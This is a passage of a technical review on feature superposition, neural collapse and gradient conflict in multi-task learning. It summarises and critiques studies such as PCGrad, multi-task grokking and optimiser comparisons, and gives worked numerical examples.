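Twelve features need a width of at least six to fit as opposite pairs with one pair per dimension. That arrangement adds almost no error when the paired months almost never occur together. The change was probably more gradual than it appears in the table. In further runs, which included features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the linear and ReLU weights were similar at widths 2 and 3 and diverged at larger widths.

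### Ten thousand words

To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used text from Wikipedia. Each example recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used about 1.6 million examples for training. Each word was a feature, and reproducing it was one of 10,000 tasks.

With 200 activations, words with related meanings had similar vectors, which formed clusters of verbs, names or sports terms. The clusters faded at 800 activations and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the weight argument. The researchers saw the clusters on two-dimensional maps of the vectors, which can exaggerate clusters, and did not report a statistic for the clustering.

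In the network with 1,000 activations, the weights for the twelve month names formed a circle. The months form the same circle in the data, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. Seasonal words lay near their months in the weights, so "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a text that lists every month does not produce a false "Christmas".

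As further evidence, the researchers trained a linear decoder to recover the months from the activations, and it explained 98% of their variance. This is weaker support than it appears, because a linear decoder can also cancel overlaps, as a head with weights (1, −0.75) did in the two-feature example at the start. If the months had twelve dimensions that other features barely used, the decoder could separate them without any constructive interference.

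A better test compares a word on its own with the same word in context. If interference were only noise, the network would reproduce a word best when no other word was present. Instead, the network barely reproduced "Beatles" alone, but explained more than half its variance in real text, where names of band members and related words were usually present. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out examples containing "Beatles", 81% of those containing "Christmas", and all of those containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure.

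The network still needed its ReLU in these cases. A text about Liverpool bands raises the output for "Beatles" whether or not the word appears, and a negative bias prevents most of the resulting false positives. The overlap is constructive in typical texts, but in unusual contexts it leaves too little signal to overcome the bias, so the network reproduces the word poorly.

Constructive interference was not the main mechanism for most words. In a network with 800 activations, with a threshold of about half the variance explained, the researchers counted 522 words in linear superposition, all among the most frequent, and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. By their definitions, the remaining 5,405 words were mostly below the threshold with either kind of decoder. A sensible position in the map also does not mean that the network stores a word accurately. Words for which it explained less than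 30% of the variance still clustered by meaning, because the network had placed them along directions that belong mainly to more common related words.

The clusters and circles also appeared with a different collection of web text, and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words in its input so far. None of these networks learned to predict text, so the results show how reconstruction tasks affect shared activations. They only suggest an explanation for similar shapes in language models.

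### Sharing by convenience and sharing by structure

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share dimensions. Incidental interference arises when features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, reuse the same dimensions to save space. Structural interference arises when the overlap reflects a real relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week.

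Their example of structural interference has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. The two games are unrelated, so their subspaces are at right angles.

The distinction is useful, but the shape alone is not enough to tell which kind is present, because a ReLU autoencoder would also arrange three unrelated sparse features in a triangle. Knowing which features occur together helps. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a recognisable shape matches the correlations in the data, as the circle of months does.

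Some structured shapes arise without correlations between features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network learned something close to a map. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy on the task from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22%. The cities' representations overlap because they encode two continuous coordinates that the task requires, not because they help reconstruct one another.

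### How strongly the data fix the arrangement

If correlations determine the geometry, separate networks trained on the same data should arrange their features similarly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small linear classifiers. Each input held evidence for k classes. The network compressed the input to m activations and then had to identify the class with the most evidence.

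The researchers used three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, all inputs were independent. In the paired data, evidence for one class always came with evidence for a partner class. In the globally correlated data, the classes lay on a circle and neighbours tended to be active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks from different random seeds. They computed the cosines between all the class vectors in each network and correlated these cosines between networks, for all 45 pairs of seeds. A score of 1 means two networks have the same arrangement of class vectors up to rotation.

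| Classes, activations | Uncorrelated | Paired | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30, 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90, 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Without correlations, which features overlap in a given network is close to arbitrary, so whether two particular tasks interfere depends on the random seed. Paired correlations fix only a few of the angles between features, so their effect shrinks as the number of classes grows.

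The same paper shows that overlap creates a weakness that does not appear on normal data. An attacker can make small changes to many inputs at once, activating features in combinations that natural data never produce. The interference between these features then adds up and changes the network's answer. None of 1,000 such attacks succeeded when the network had one dimension per class. An attack designed for one network also fooled another in 98% of cases when the data were globally correlated, but in only 5% when the data were uncorrelated, because the overlaps then differed between networks.

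Surprisingly, classes that were active together in the paired data ended up with vectors at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues call this interference avoidance, and it looks like the opposite of what happened with the months and the Beatles. The difference probably lies in what the outputs require. If two features have equal variance and correlation c, the variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + c and the variance of their difference is proportional to 1 − c. When c is high, an autoencoder that stores only the sum can reproduce most of both features. A classifier that has to decide which of two classes has more evidence needs the difference, which is lost when the features share a direction. Correlated features therefore help each other when their tasks depend on what they have in common and hurt each other when the tasks depend on telling them apart.

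The researchers found consistent arrangements in image classifiers too. In networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the pattern of overlaps correlated between seeds at 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cat and dog had similar vectors. A network pretrained on millions of other images classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but its class vectors were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between seeds. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the consistent pattern came from classes that the network confused, and that it disappeared when the network no longer confused them.

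### Several classifiers on one representation

The equal spacing is an example of neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes. When a classifier keeps training after it gets every training example right, the last-layer activations for each class shrink towards their average. Measured from their common centre, these class averages end up with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average. With C classes, every pair of directions has cosine −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible. Two classes point in opposite directions, three form a triangle, and C classes need C − 1 dimensions. Researchers call this shape a simplex equiangular tight frame.

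*Neural Collapse in Multi-Task Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to a shared backbone with one classifier per task. When each task has its own inputs, the classifier and features for each task converge to a simplex, as they would in ordinary training. When every input has a label for every task, each task's classifier still forms a simplex, and the simplices of different tasks are at right angles to each other. The shared activation for an input then converges to a scaled sum of the weight vectors for its correct labels. The paper supports these results with theoretical guarantees and experiments.

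Suppose a network labels each photograph by animal (cat, dog or horse) and by place (indoors or outdoors). The three animal vectors form a triangle in a plane, and the two place vectors point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A photograph of a cat outdoors has an activation proportional to the cat vector plus the outdoors vector. The animal head takes the dot product of this sum with each animal vector, and the outdoors vector contributes exactly 0. Neither head receives any interference, even though the two labels share all three activations.

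A task with K classes takes up K − 1 dimensions, so ten tasks of ten classes need 90 dimensions in total for their simplices to all be at right angles. In a narrower backbone, the tasks compete again for dimensions.

Wang and colleagues also found that correlation between the tasks changes the geometry and makes the tasks' learned features more alike. A small calculation shows why both results make sense. Suppose two yes-or-no tasks have labels s₁ and s₂ of +1 or −1, and the activation is s₁u₁ + s₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors with cosine c. Task 1's head projects the activation onto u₁ and gets s₁ + c·s₂. Its margin, how far the output lies on the correct side of zero, is 1 + c when the labels agree and 1 − c when they disagree.

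If the labels are independent, they agree half the time, and increasing c from 0 to 0.3 raises the average cross-entropy loss from 0.313 to 0.322. Right angles are better in this case because the loss rises more when the margin shrinks than it falls when the margin grows by the same amount. If the labels agree on 90% of the inputs, the same increase in c lowers the loss to 0.287, even after shrinking the activations to keep their average squared length the same, so some overlap is better than none.

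On the 10% of inputs whose labels disagree, however, the margin falls from 1 to 0.63. A network trained on photographs in which horses are nearly always outdoors would become slightly better at recognizing horses outdoors and worse at recognizing a horse in a kitchen. The same pattern occurs with "Beatles" in an unusual context, and an average over typical test data would hide it.

The collapsed state is an ideal that many useful backbones never reach. *Directional Neural Collapse for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* studies frozen backbones trained without labels and used for many tasks. It links both good performance from a few labelled examples and low interference between tasks to a weaker property, in which examples of the same class vary little along the directions that separate classes but may vary a great deal along others. This fits the photograph example, where the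 place label changes the activation only at right angles to the animal vectors and so never disturbs the animal head.

### Transformers that learn two or three kinds of arithmetic

Modular arithmetic provides a test in which tasks share inputs and follow exactly known rules. With base 97, results wrap around to 0 on reaching 97. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* trained a two-layer transformer with 128 activations per token to compute x + y and x × y for the same pair of numbers, using a shared trunk and a separate head for each operation. A second version added x² + y² as a third task. Training used half of the 9,409 possible pairs.

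Such networks often grok, meaning that they first memorise their training examples and much later, sometimes after thousands more steps, begin to answer unseen ones correctly. Both versions grokked at every nonzero level of weight decay, but neither did without it, even in runs of up to 250,000 steps.

With weight decay 1.0, the three-task networks learned to generalise in the same order for all three random seeds:

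| Seed | x × y | x² + y² | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17,900 steps | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 137 | 15,700 steps | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| 2024 | 12,300 steps | 13,000 | 13,900 |

The paper presents this order as a general result, but it was less consistent at lower weight decay. The full order held strictly in only 6 of the 15 three-task runs, though multiplication came first or tied for first in 14. With two tasks, multiplication led addition by an average of 67 to 200 steps at weight decays of 0.2 and above, far less than the variation between seeds. At 0.1, addition came first on average, according to the paper's table.

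Joint training had a much clearer effect on speed. At weight decay 1.0, networks trained on one of these operations alone generalised after 2,000 to 3,100 steps. Networks trained on two operations took about 10,000 to 16,000 steps, and those trained on three took 13,900 to 30,500 steps to generalise on all three. Training three separate networks one after another would have taken fewer steps than the fastest joint run. The interference slowed learning, but the joint networks still reached nearly perfect accuracy on every task.

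What the tasks share is less clear. The cosines between the weights of different heads were close to zero, between −0.01 and 0.008 with three tasks, and the paper concludes that the tasks read from separate directions. But each head has 128 × 97 = 12,416 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.01. The cosines would therefore probably be near zero even if the heads read from the same dimensions in unrelated ways. The complete separation that Wang and colleagues describe is also impossible here. A full simplex for 97 classes takes up 96 dimensions, so even two simplexes at right angles would need 192, and the trunk has 128.

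In a companion paper, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained three-task networks of three sizes and found, for each task, the ten directions that mattered most to its gradients. Removing addition's directions from a trained network lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and on the other two tasks by less than 1 point. This is better evidence that the network computes the three operations separately, because the experiment measures an effect on the outputs.

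Xu also found that the total change in the weights over training lay almost entirely along a few directions. Keeping two to six of them was enough to recover 95% of the original accuracy on every task, and removing any one of the first three ruined all three tasks. Xu interprets these directions as shared infrastructure, but they would appear even if the tasks shared nothing. If three tasks learned at the same time using entirely separate weights, their combined change would still form a single direction in the space of all weights, and deleting it would erase all three.

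There is some evidence of feature reuse. Because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could compute x² + y² from x + y and xy. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, examined which inputs the network's main training updates affected most, and compared the patterns with the periodic functions that networks use for modular addition. When the network learned all three tasks together, the pattern for x² + y² resembled the addition pattern more than when it learned x² + y² alone. However, combinations of additive and multiplicative features explained only 16% of the variation in the pattern for x² + y².

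At weight decay 1.0, the network generalised on x² + y² before x + y, which also complicates the idea that x² + y² is built on addition. The trunk may develop parts of the addition computation before the addition head can use them, but the experiments do not show this. A clearer test would be to train x² + y² with only addition, then with only an unrelated operation, and compare how soon the network generalises on x² + y² in each case.

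## Gradient alignment and conflict during training

The arithmetic networks eventually learned every task, but learning them together took several times longer than learning them separately. Delays like this arise because each task's update to the shared weights also changes the other tasks' losses.

Let g₁ and g₂ again be the two tasks' gradients on the shared weights and η the step size. Let H₂ be the matrix of second derivatives of task 2's loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A gradient step for task 1 changes task 2's loss by

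−η g₁ · g₂ + ½ η² g₁ᵀH₂g₁,

plus smaller terms with higher powers of η. The first term is the effect described earlier, which harms task 2 when the gradients conflict, meaning that their cosine is negative. The second term depends on the curvature of task 2's loss along task 1's step.

Orthogonal gradients make the first term zero but leave the second, so they are neutral only to first order. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0, 1) and η = 0.1, and task 2's loss has curvature 10 along the first weight. Task 1's step then raises task 2's loss by ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05, the same increase as in the earlier example, where the gradients had a dot product of −0.5. Halving the step size would halve the increase from conflict but cut the increase from curvature to a quarter.

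Positive alignment does not guarantee a benefit either. If g₁ · g₂ = 0.5 and the curvature is again 10, task 1's step helps task 2 only when η is below 0.1. Once task 2 has reached a minimum of its loss, g₂ is zero and the curvature cannot be negative in any direction, so to second order, task 1's steps can only raise task 2's loss or leave it unchanged. Forgetting in sequential training starts from this situation.

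One way to measure the whole effect, curvature included, is to take the step and look. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning*, did this with a one-step lookahead. They updated the shared weights for task i alone, recomputed task j's loss on the same batch, and defined the transference from i to j as

1 − (task j's loss after the step) / (task j's loss before it).

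Transference from task i to task j is the fraction by which a step on task i's gradient lowers task j's loss. To first order, it is proportional to gᵢ · gⱼ divided by task j's loss, so it can differ between the two directions even though the dot product is the same. For example, if each task's step raises the other's loss by 0.05, and task 1's loss is 0.5 while task 2's is 2, the transference is −0.1 onto task 1 and −0.025 onto task 2. Because the dot product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them, a long, loosely aligned gradient can help more than a short, closely aligned one.

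A partner with no effect would usually get a positive score, because the "after" loss in the formula also includes an update of task j's own head. The score is therefore better suited to ranking several partners for one task than to deciding whether any of them helps.

Fifty and colleagues found that a gradient step for one task often raised the other tasks' losses, by amounts that differed between tasks but changed little between training runs. They also trained a network on pairs of overlapping clothing photographs, one on the left and one on the right. On some batches, a step for the left photograph alone lowered the total loss more than a step for both. They attributed this to high curvature along the right photograph's gradient.

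### Conflict between tasks that could share a feature

Two tasks can have conflicting gradients even when one feature would serve both of them. Take the backbone with a single activation b · x, head weights a₁ and a₂, and inputs that are uncorrelated with variance 1. The target directions w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and cosine ρ. If the loss is half the mean squared error, task t's gradient on b is aₜ(aₜb − wₜ). While b is still close to zero, this is about −aₜwₜ, so

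g₁ · g₂ = a₁a₂ρ.

At ρ = 0.9, the tasks can share the activation and each lose only 5% of its signal. But if the random initial heads are 0.6 and −0.4, the dot product of the tasks' gradients is −0.216. Task 1 pushes b towards w₁, while task 2 pushes b away from w₂ because task 2's head is negative.

The conflict ends when a head weight changes sign. The first joint step moves b along 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂, which has a dot product of 0.14 with w₂. Task 2 would now do better with a positive head weight, so its weight rises from −0.4 and eventually crosses zero. From then on, both tasks push b the same way, so the conflict has delayed learning without changing the solution.

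If the heads start at exactly 0.5 and −0.5, neither changes sign. The joint step moves b along w₁ − w₂, which suits a positive head for task 1 and a negative head for task 2. Training then converges to a point where b lies along the difference between the two targets and the model misses 95% of each task's signal. This point is a saddle, so training can escape it if the heads are at all imbalanced, but the escape is slow when the imbalance is small.

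With many activations, the product a₁a₂ becomes the dot product of the two heads' weight vectors. Two random vectors of 512 weights typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.04, so in a wide linear backbone the gradient cosine starts near zero whether or not the tasks are related. A measurement at that stage mostly reflects the heads' initial weights.

### Projecting out the conflict

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflict from the gradients before each step. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), leaves two gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient its component along the other:

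g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and likewise for g₂. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5 and ‖g₂‖² is 1.25. This gives g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), which is at right angles to g₂. The other gradient becomes (0, 1). The network then takes a step along the sum, (0.8, 1.4), instead of (0.5, 1).

For two tasks, this is equivalent to choosing new task weights at every step. With c as the size of the negative dot product, the sum of the two projected gradients equals

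(1 + c/‖g₁‖²) g₁ + (1 + c/‖g₂‖²) g₂.

PCGrad gives the larger weight to the task with the shorter gradient. In the example the weights are 1.5 and 1.4, so the direction hardly changes, and the main effect is a 44% longer step. If the step is scaled back to its ordinary length and η = 0.1, task 1's loss falls by about 0.055 instead of 0.050, and task 2's by 0.069 instead of 0.075. When the gradients have equal lengths, PCGrad lengthens the step without changing its direction. In the example with heads of 0.5 and −0.5, it would take the network to the same saddle faster.

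PCGrad makes a larger difference when one gradient is much longer. Suppose g₁ is (10, 0) and g₂ is still (−0.5, 1). To first order, the ordinary step raises task 2's loss by 0.375 and lowers task 1's by 9.5. PCGrad weights g₁ by 1.05 and g₂ by 5. Its step lowers task 2's loss by 0.1, but the reduction in task 1's loss shrinks to 8.

Yu and colleagues attributed the harm to conflict combined with a large difference in gradient length and high curvature, a combination they called the "tragic triad", and stated that conflict alone is not harmful. Under high curvature, an ordinary gradient step improves the dominant task less than its gradient would predict and harms the other task more.

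They proved that under these three conditions, and with a large enough step size, the total loss after one PCGrad step is no higher than after one ordinary step. The condition on conflict and length requires the gradient cosine to be at most −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖/(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). The cosine is −0.45 in both examples. The example with the long gradient meets the condition because its threshold is −0.22, while the original example does not because its threshold is −0.99.

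The theorem is weakened by its requirement that the step size η be at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the joint gradient. If that curvature is constant, an ordinary gradient step this long does not lower the total loss. The theorem therefore covers cases where a smaller learning rate would also have helped. The experimental evidence for PCGrad was stronger and included an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning.

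*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) shows that with three or more tasks, PCGrad's combined step can still conflict with one task's gradient. PCGrad projects each gradient against the others only once, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Projecting repeatedly until no conflict remains solves this, but the result depends on the order of the tasks.

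PCGrad has nothing to remove when the task gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports this for a model trained both to interpret and to generate images, where PCGrad reduced to a plain sum of the gradients and the difference in their lengths remained.

### Whether conflict causes negative transfer

Gradient conflict can worsen a network's fit to its training data without worsening its predictions on new data. Suppose two tasks depend on the same single weight, whose true value is 1. The estimate from noisy examples is 1.2 for task 1 and 0.9 for task 2. Everywhere between those values, the two gradients have cosine −1, the strongest possible conflict. With equal amounts of data, joint training settles at 1.05. Both tasks fit their training examples worse than they would alone, but both end up closer to the true value because the opposing gradients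 average out some of the noise.

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) tested the link between gradient conflict and transfer in trained networks. They used five benchmarks: FashionMNIST (small photographs of clothing), CIFAR-100 (split into 20 tasks of five classes each), CelebA (40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs), Cityscapes (labeling street scenes and estimating depth) and GLUE (a set of language tests). After tuning the training settings, they ran three random seeds.

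In the FashionMNIST setting, it was known in advance which partner task should help. The images were split into two tasks of 25,000 examples. The target task was to classify one half, and the helpful partner task was to classify the other. The harmful partner used the same images as the helpful one, but with randomly shuffled labels.

The researchers compared test accuracy at equal training loss and found that the curves for the joint and single-task runs separated early. The helpful partner gave higher accuracy and the noisy partner lower accuracy when the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and the gaps lasted for the rest of training. If the noisy partner had only stopped the network from fitting the target task, the joint run would have followed the same curve as the single-task run and stopped earlier.

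The other four settings showed similar early gaps for the tasks that gained or lost most. Joint training also usually ended with a higher training loss, but that cannot explain a gap between networks with the same training loss.

Mueller and colleagues also could not explain the gaps with three properties that researchers have linked to generalisation in single-task training: sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly), how much gradients vary between examples, and how sensitive the predictions are to the weights early in training. In CIFAR-100, joint training made the solution sharper for both the fruit and vegetable task, which lost 8.8 points, and the large herbivore task, which gained 3.9.

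They then varied the amount of conflict directly by grouping a few CIFAR-100 target tasks with random sets of partners, in groups of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. For each group, they measured the cosine between the target task's gradient and the joint gradient. A lower cosine went with worse values on all three properties but had almost no relationship with test accuracy. For the fish task, the group with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

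This experiment confounds conflict with the number of tasks. The joint gradient includes the target task's own gradient, so the cosine between the two falls as the group grows, even without conflict. For k orthogonal gradients of equal length, it is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Larger groups also bring more training data, which could offset some harm from conflict. The result shows that this cosine is a poor predictor of transfer, but it is weaker evidence that conflict does no harm.

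Gradient angles also do not match transfer in two applied studies, although neither study draws that conclusion. *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) trained networks on records of business processes to predict the next activity, when it would happen, and how much time the process had left. In one convolutional network, the average angles between the tasks' gradients were 92°, 100° and 106°, which indicates mild conflict. Joint training still clearly improved next-activity prediction in all three architectures and mostly left the time predictions unchanged. With an LSTM, next-activity prediction improved by roughly 10 percentage points on most of the nine datasets. The study suggests that gradients so close to orthogonal may have limited negative transfer.

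Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, reports that joint training lowered the share of variance explained (R²) from 0.90 to 0.84 for electrical resistivity and from 0.83 to 0.72 for hardness. Kang blames conflicting gradients, which arose because the two properties depend on an alloy's composition in different ways, and cites angles of 66° to 75° between the gradients. But an angle below 90° has a positive cosine, so by the usual definition these gradients were mildly aligned.

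PCGrad raised the hardness score to 0.855, above the single-task result. It changes only gradients that conflict, so there must have been conflict at some steps even though the reported angles showed none. These conflicts may have been noise. Only 560 of the 37,818 training examples had hardness labels, so a random batch of 32 would contain about half a hardness example on average, and the loss gave each hardness example 65 times the weight of a resistivity example.

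One could instead remove conflict by giving each task its own copy of the layers where gradients conflict. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, report that this led to overfitting in transformers. They note that the role of conflict is still debated, and that their finding fits the view that some conflict acts as regularisation. In the example with a single weight, separate copies would likewise leave each task with its own noisy estimate.

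### Special optimisers and weighted sums

By 2022, researchers had proposed many other ways of combining task gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with a plain sum of the losses on image and reinforcement-learning benchmarks. No method beat the plain sum consistently. The differences either were not statistically significant or disappeared when the plain sum had ordinary regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods work partly as regularisers. Most also need a separate gradient for each task, which makes training slower.

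In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained Transformers to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90% to trace the curve of best trade-offs that fixed weights could reach between the two tasks. PCGrad and the other multi-task optimization methods landed on the same curve, so a weighted sum of the two losses could have matched each of them. The weights these methods gave the tasks also barely changed during training. With two tasks, PCGrad is algebraically a form of reweighting, which fits these results.

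When the data were very uneven, fixed weights did better than methods that set the weights automatically. With 41 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones, a weighted sum of the losses, with weights of about 0.3 and 0.7, gave the best test results on both languages. The automatic methods used nearly equal weights.

Xin and colleagues made two comparisons that help explain why earlier papers reported larger gains. Changing which three learning rates they tried affected the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed, so an undertuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Computing separate task gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained on a plain weighted sum, ran at about that slower speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

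The two papers disagree about whether equal weights are enough. Later experiments suggest that the answer depends on gradient lengths and network size.

In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 19 sets of fixed loss weights. The sets that worked best had task gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. The cosine between task gradients did not help identify good weights, because multiplying a loss by a constant does not change the direction of its gradient. On Cityscapes, networks trained with equal weights performed 10.6% worse than single-task networks on average, while those trained with the best of 20 searched sets performed 1.4% better.

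Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, found that the imbalance between vision tasks correlated strongly with the lengths of their gradients and not with the angles between them. Scaling each loss according to its gradient's length did about as well as a computationally intensive search for loss weights.

In *On the Potential of Multi-Task Learning in Predictive Process Monitoring*, thirteen ways of combining the tasks, including equal weighting, performed about equally well in full-sized networks. With one convolutional encoder layer instead of three, equal weighting became one of the worst methods. On one dataset it was 4.2% worse on average than single-task training, while weighting each loss by its inverse was 20.7% better. The one-activation backbone gives a reason to expect this, because small differences in loss weight decide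 which of two orthogonal tasks gets its only dimension.

*Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why special methods for combining task gradients might underperform. Optimisers such as Adam update the weights using momentum, a running average of gradients. With the usual settings, the newest gradient contributes only about a tenth of that average. A method can therefore produce a combined gradient that is aligned with every task while the actual update is much less aligned with each of them.

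The researchers lowered the momentum on Cityscapes to give the newest gradient more weight. The table shows scores for four methods with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Adam, usual momentum | Adam, no momentum | Muon, usual momentum | Muon, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 33.4 |
| CAGrad | 12.4 | 9.1 | −2.4 | 120.8 |
| Nash-MTL | 24.9 | 20.7 | −4.2 | 92.9 |
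| FairGrad | 4.2 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 55.9 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the gain from lower momentum as consistent, but the table only partly supports this. With Adam, lower momentum improves all four scores, but the gains for MGDA and FairGrad are smaller than the spread across three seeds. Lower momentum makes MGDA worse with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and makes every method worse with Muon.

The larger effect is that Muon itself performs well with CAGrad and Nash-MTL. Muon treats each update as a matrix and gives all its independent components equal strength. If one task supplies a component of strength 10 and another task a component of strength 1, an ordinary update favours the first task ten to one, while Muon's update treats them equally. Muon can also amplify components that are only noise, which may be why it did so badly without momentum.

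**Curvature.** Gradients can conflict even when the same weights are optimal for both tasks. Let task 1's loss be ½θ₁² and task 2's be ½(θ₂ − 0.5θ₁)², which are both minimized at (0, 0). At (1, 1), the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.25, 0.5), and their dot product is −0.25. A Newton step multiplies each gradient by the inverse Hessian of the summed loss. This gives (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), whose dot product is 0.25, and subtracting both from (1, 1) reaches the minimum in one update.

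*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that SOAP, an optimiser that approximates Newton steps, produced well-aligned steps for the two objectives of small files and accurate images, while Adam's steps for them conflicted.

The proof assumes that both gradients shrink to zero at the same point, as they do in the example. If the objectives trade off against each other, their gradients at the joint minimum are equal and opposite, and no rescaling can align them. SOAP reduced the conflict in the experiments, but some conflict between file size and accuracy is unavoidable.

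### When the gradient cosine is informative

A gradient cosine may still be useful for choosing which tasks to train together, even if removing conflict during training helps little. Khan gives conditions under which the cosine matches the correlation between the tasks' labels, and therefore the total correlation they share. For a linear model with input covariance matrix Σ, task t's gradient at the start of training points along Σwₜ. The dot product of two gradients is then proportional to w₁ᵀΣ²w₂, which has one more factor of Σ than the covariance of the labels, w₁ᵀΣw₂.

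This explains the earlier case in which the labels had a small positive correlation but the gradients had a negative cosine. The inputs had variances 4 and 1, and the targets were (1, 1) and (−1, 5). The label covariance is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = 1. The inner product of the gradients uses the squared variances, 16 and 1, as weights instead, which gives 16 × (−1) + 1 × 5 = −11.

Whitening the inputs, the rescaling described earlier, makes the signs match. For the ranking of task pairs to match as well, Khan's theorem requires the tasks to have equal signal strength and equal label noise. With unequal noise, a pair with cosine 0.9 can rank below a pair with cosine 0.5. If the first pair's noise variance is three times its signal variance, its label correlation is 0.23, while the second pair, if noise-free, has a label correlation of 0.5.

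The theorem also leaves out the heads, whose own cosine multiplies this one in a shared backbone.

The cosine between two tasks' gradients also depends on the examples used to measure it. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* studies how sharing examples affects this cosine in networks that predict molecular properties. Laboratories often test different properties on different molecules. The study defines overlap as the number of molecules measured for both tasks divided by the number measured for at least one.

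Across pairs of 27 tasks of predicting drug side effects, all measured on the same 1,427 compounds, the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.94 with the correlation between their labels. When labels were removed to reduce the overlap between the compounds labeled for each task, this relationship weakened. The correlation stayed above 0.65 when the overlap was above 40%, but it was under 0.25 and no longer statistically significant when the overlap was below 30%. Many standard collections of molecular data have far less overlap than that, with a median of 7.8% across 210 pairs of datasets.

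By this standard, Kang's gradient angles say little about how the alloy tasks are related, because the three properties came from largely different samples.

Gradients from entirely separate examples can contain information about how tasks are related, although the study further concludes that they contain none. Suppose two linear tasks have the same target direction w, and each has many examples drawn from the same distribution, with none in common. Both gradients then point almost exactly along Σw, and without separate heads their cosine is close to 1. The difficulty arises when the examples are few or come from different distributions. For the two house tasks, for example, drawing the second task's houses from another city moved that part of the cosine from 0.98 to 0.

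The researchers estimate that half of the decline comes from noise in the label correlations they used as a benchmark. They could calculate these only from molecules measured for both tasks, and the correlations became noisier as the number of such molecules fell. The threshold of 30% to 40% is therefore better read as specific to this dataset and sample size than as a general limit.

Within its limits, the cosine predicted transfer in this study. Across task pairs, it had a correlation of 0.71 with the average benefit of joint training. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. This seems to contradict Mueller and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The molecular study compared two tasks at a time and averaged the benefit over both. Mueller and colleagues compared one task's gradient with the summed gradient of a group of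 varying size and measured only that task's accuracy.

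## Tasks trained in sequence

In joint training, when a shared feature drifts towards task 2, task 1's loss rises and its gradient grows, so the next update pulls the feature back. In sequential training, the network first learns task 1 and then trains on task 2 without task 1's data. Task 1's loss still rises when a shared feature moves, but no task 1 gradient pulls the feature back. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance catastrophic forgetting, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* traces its discovery to 1989.

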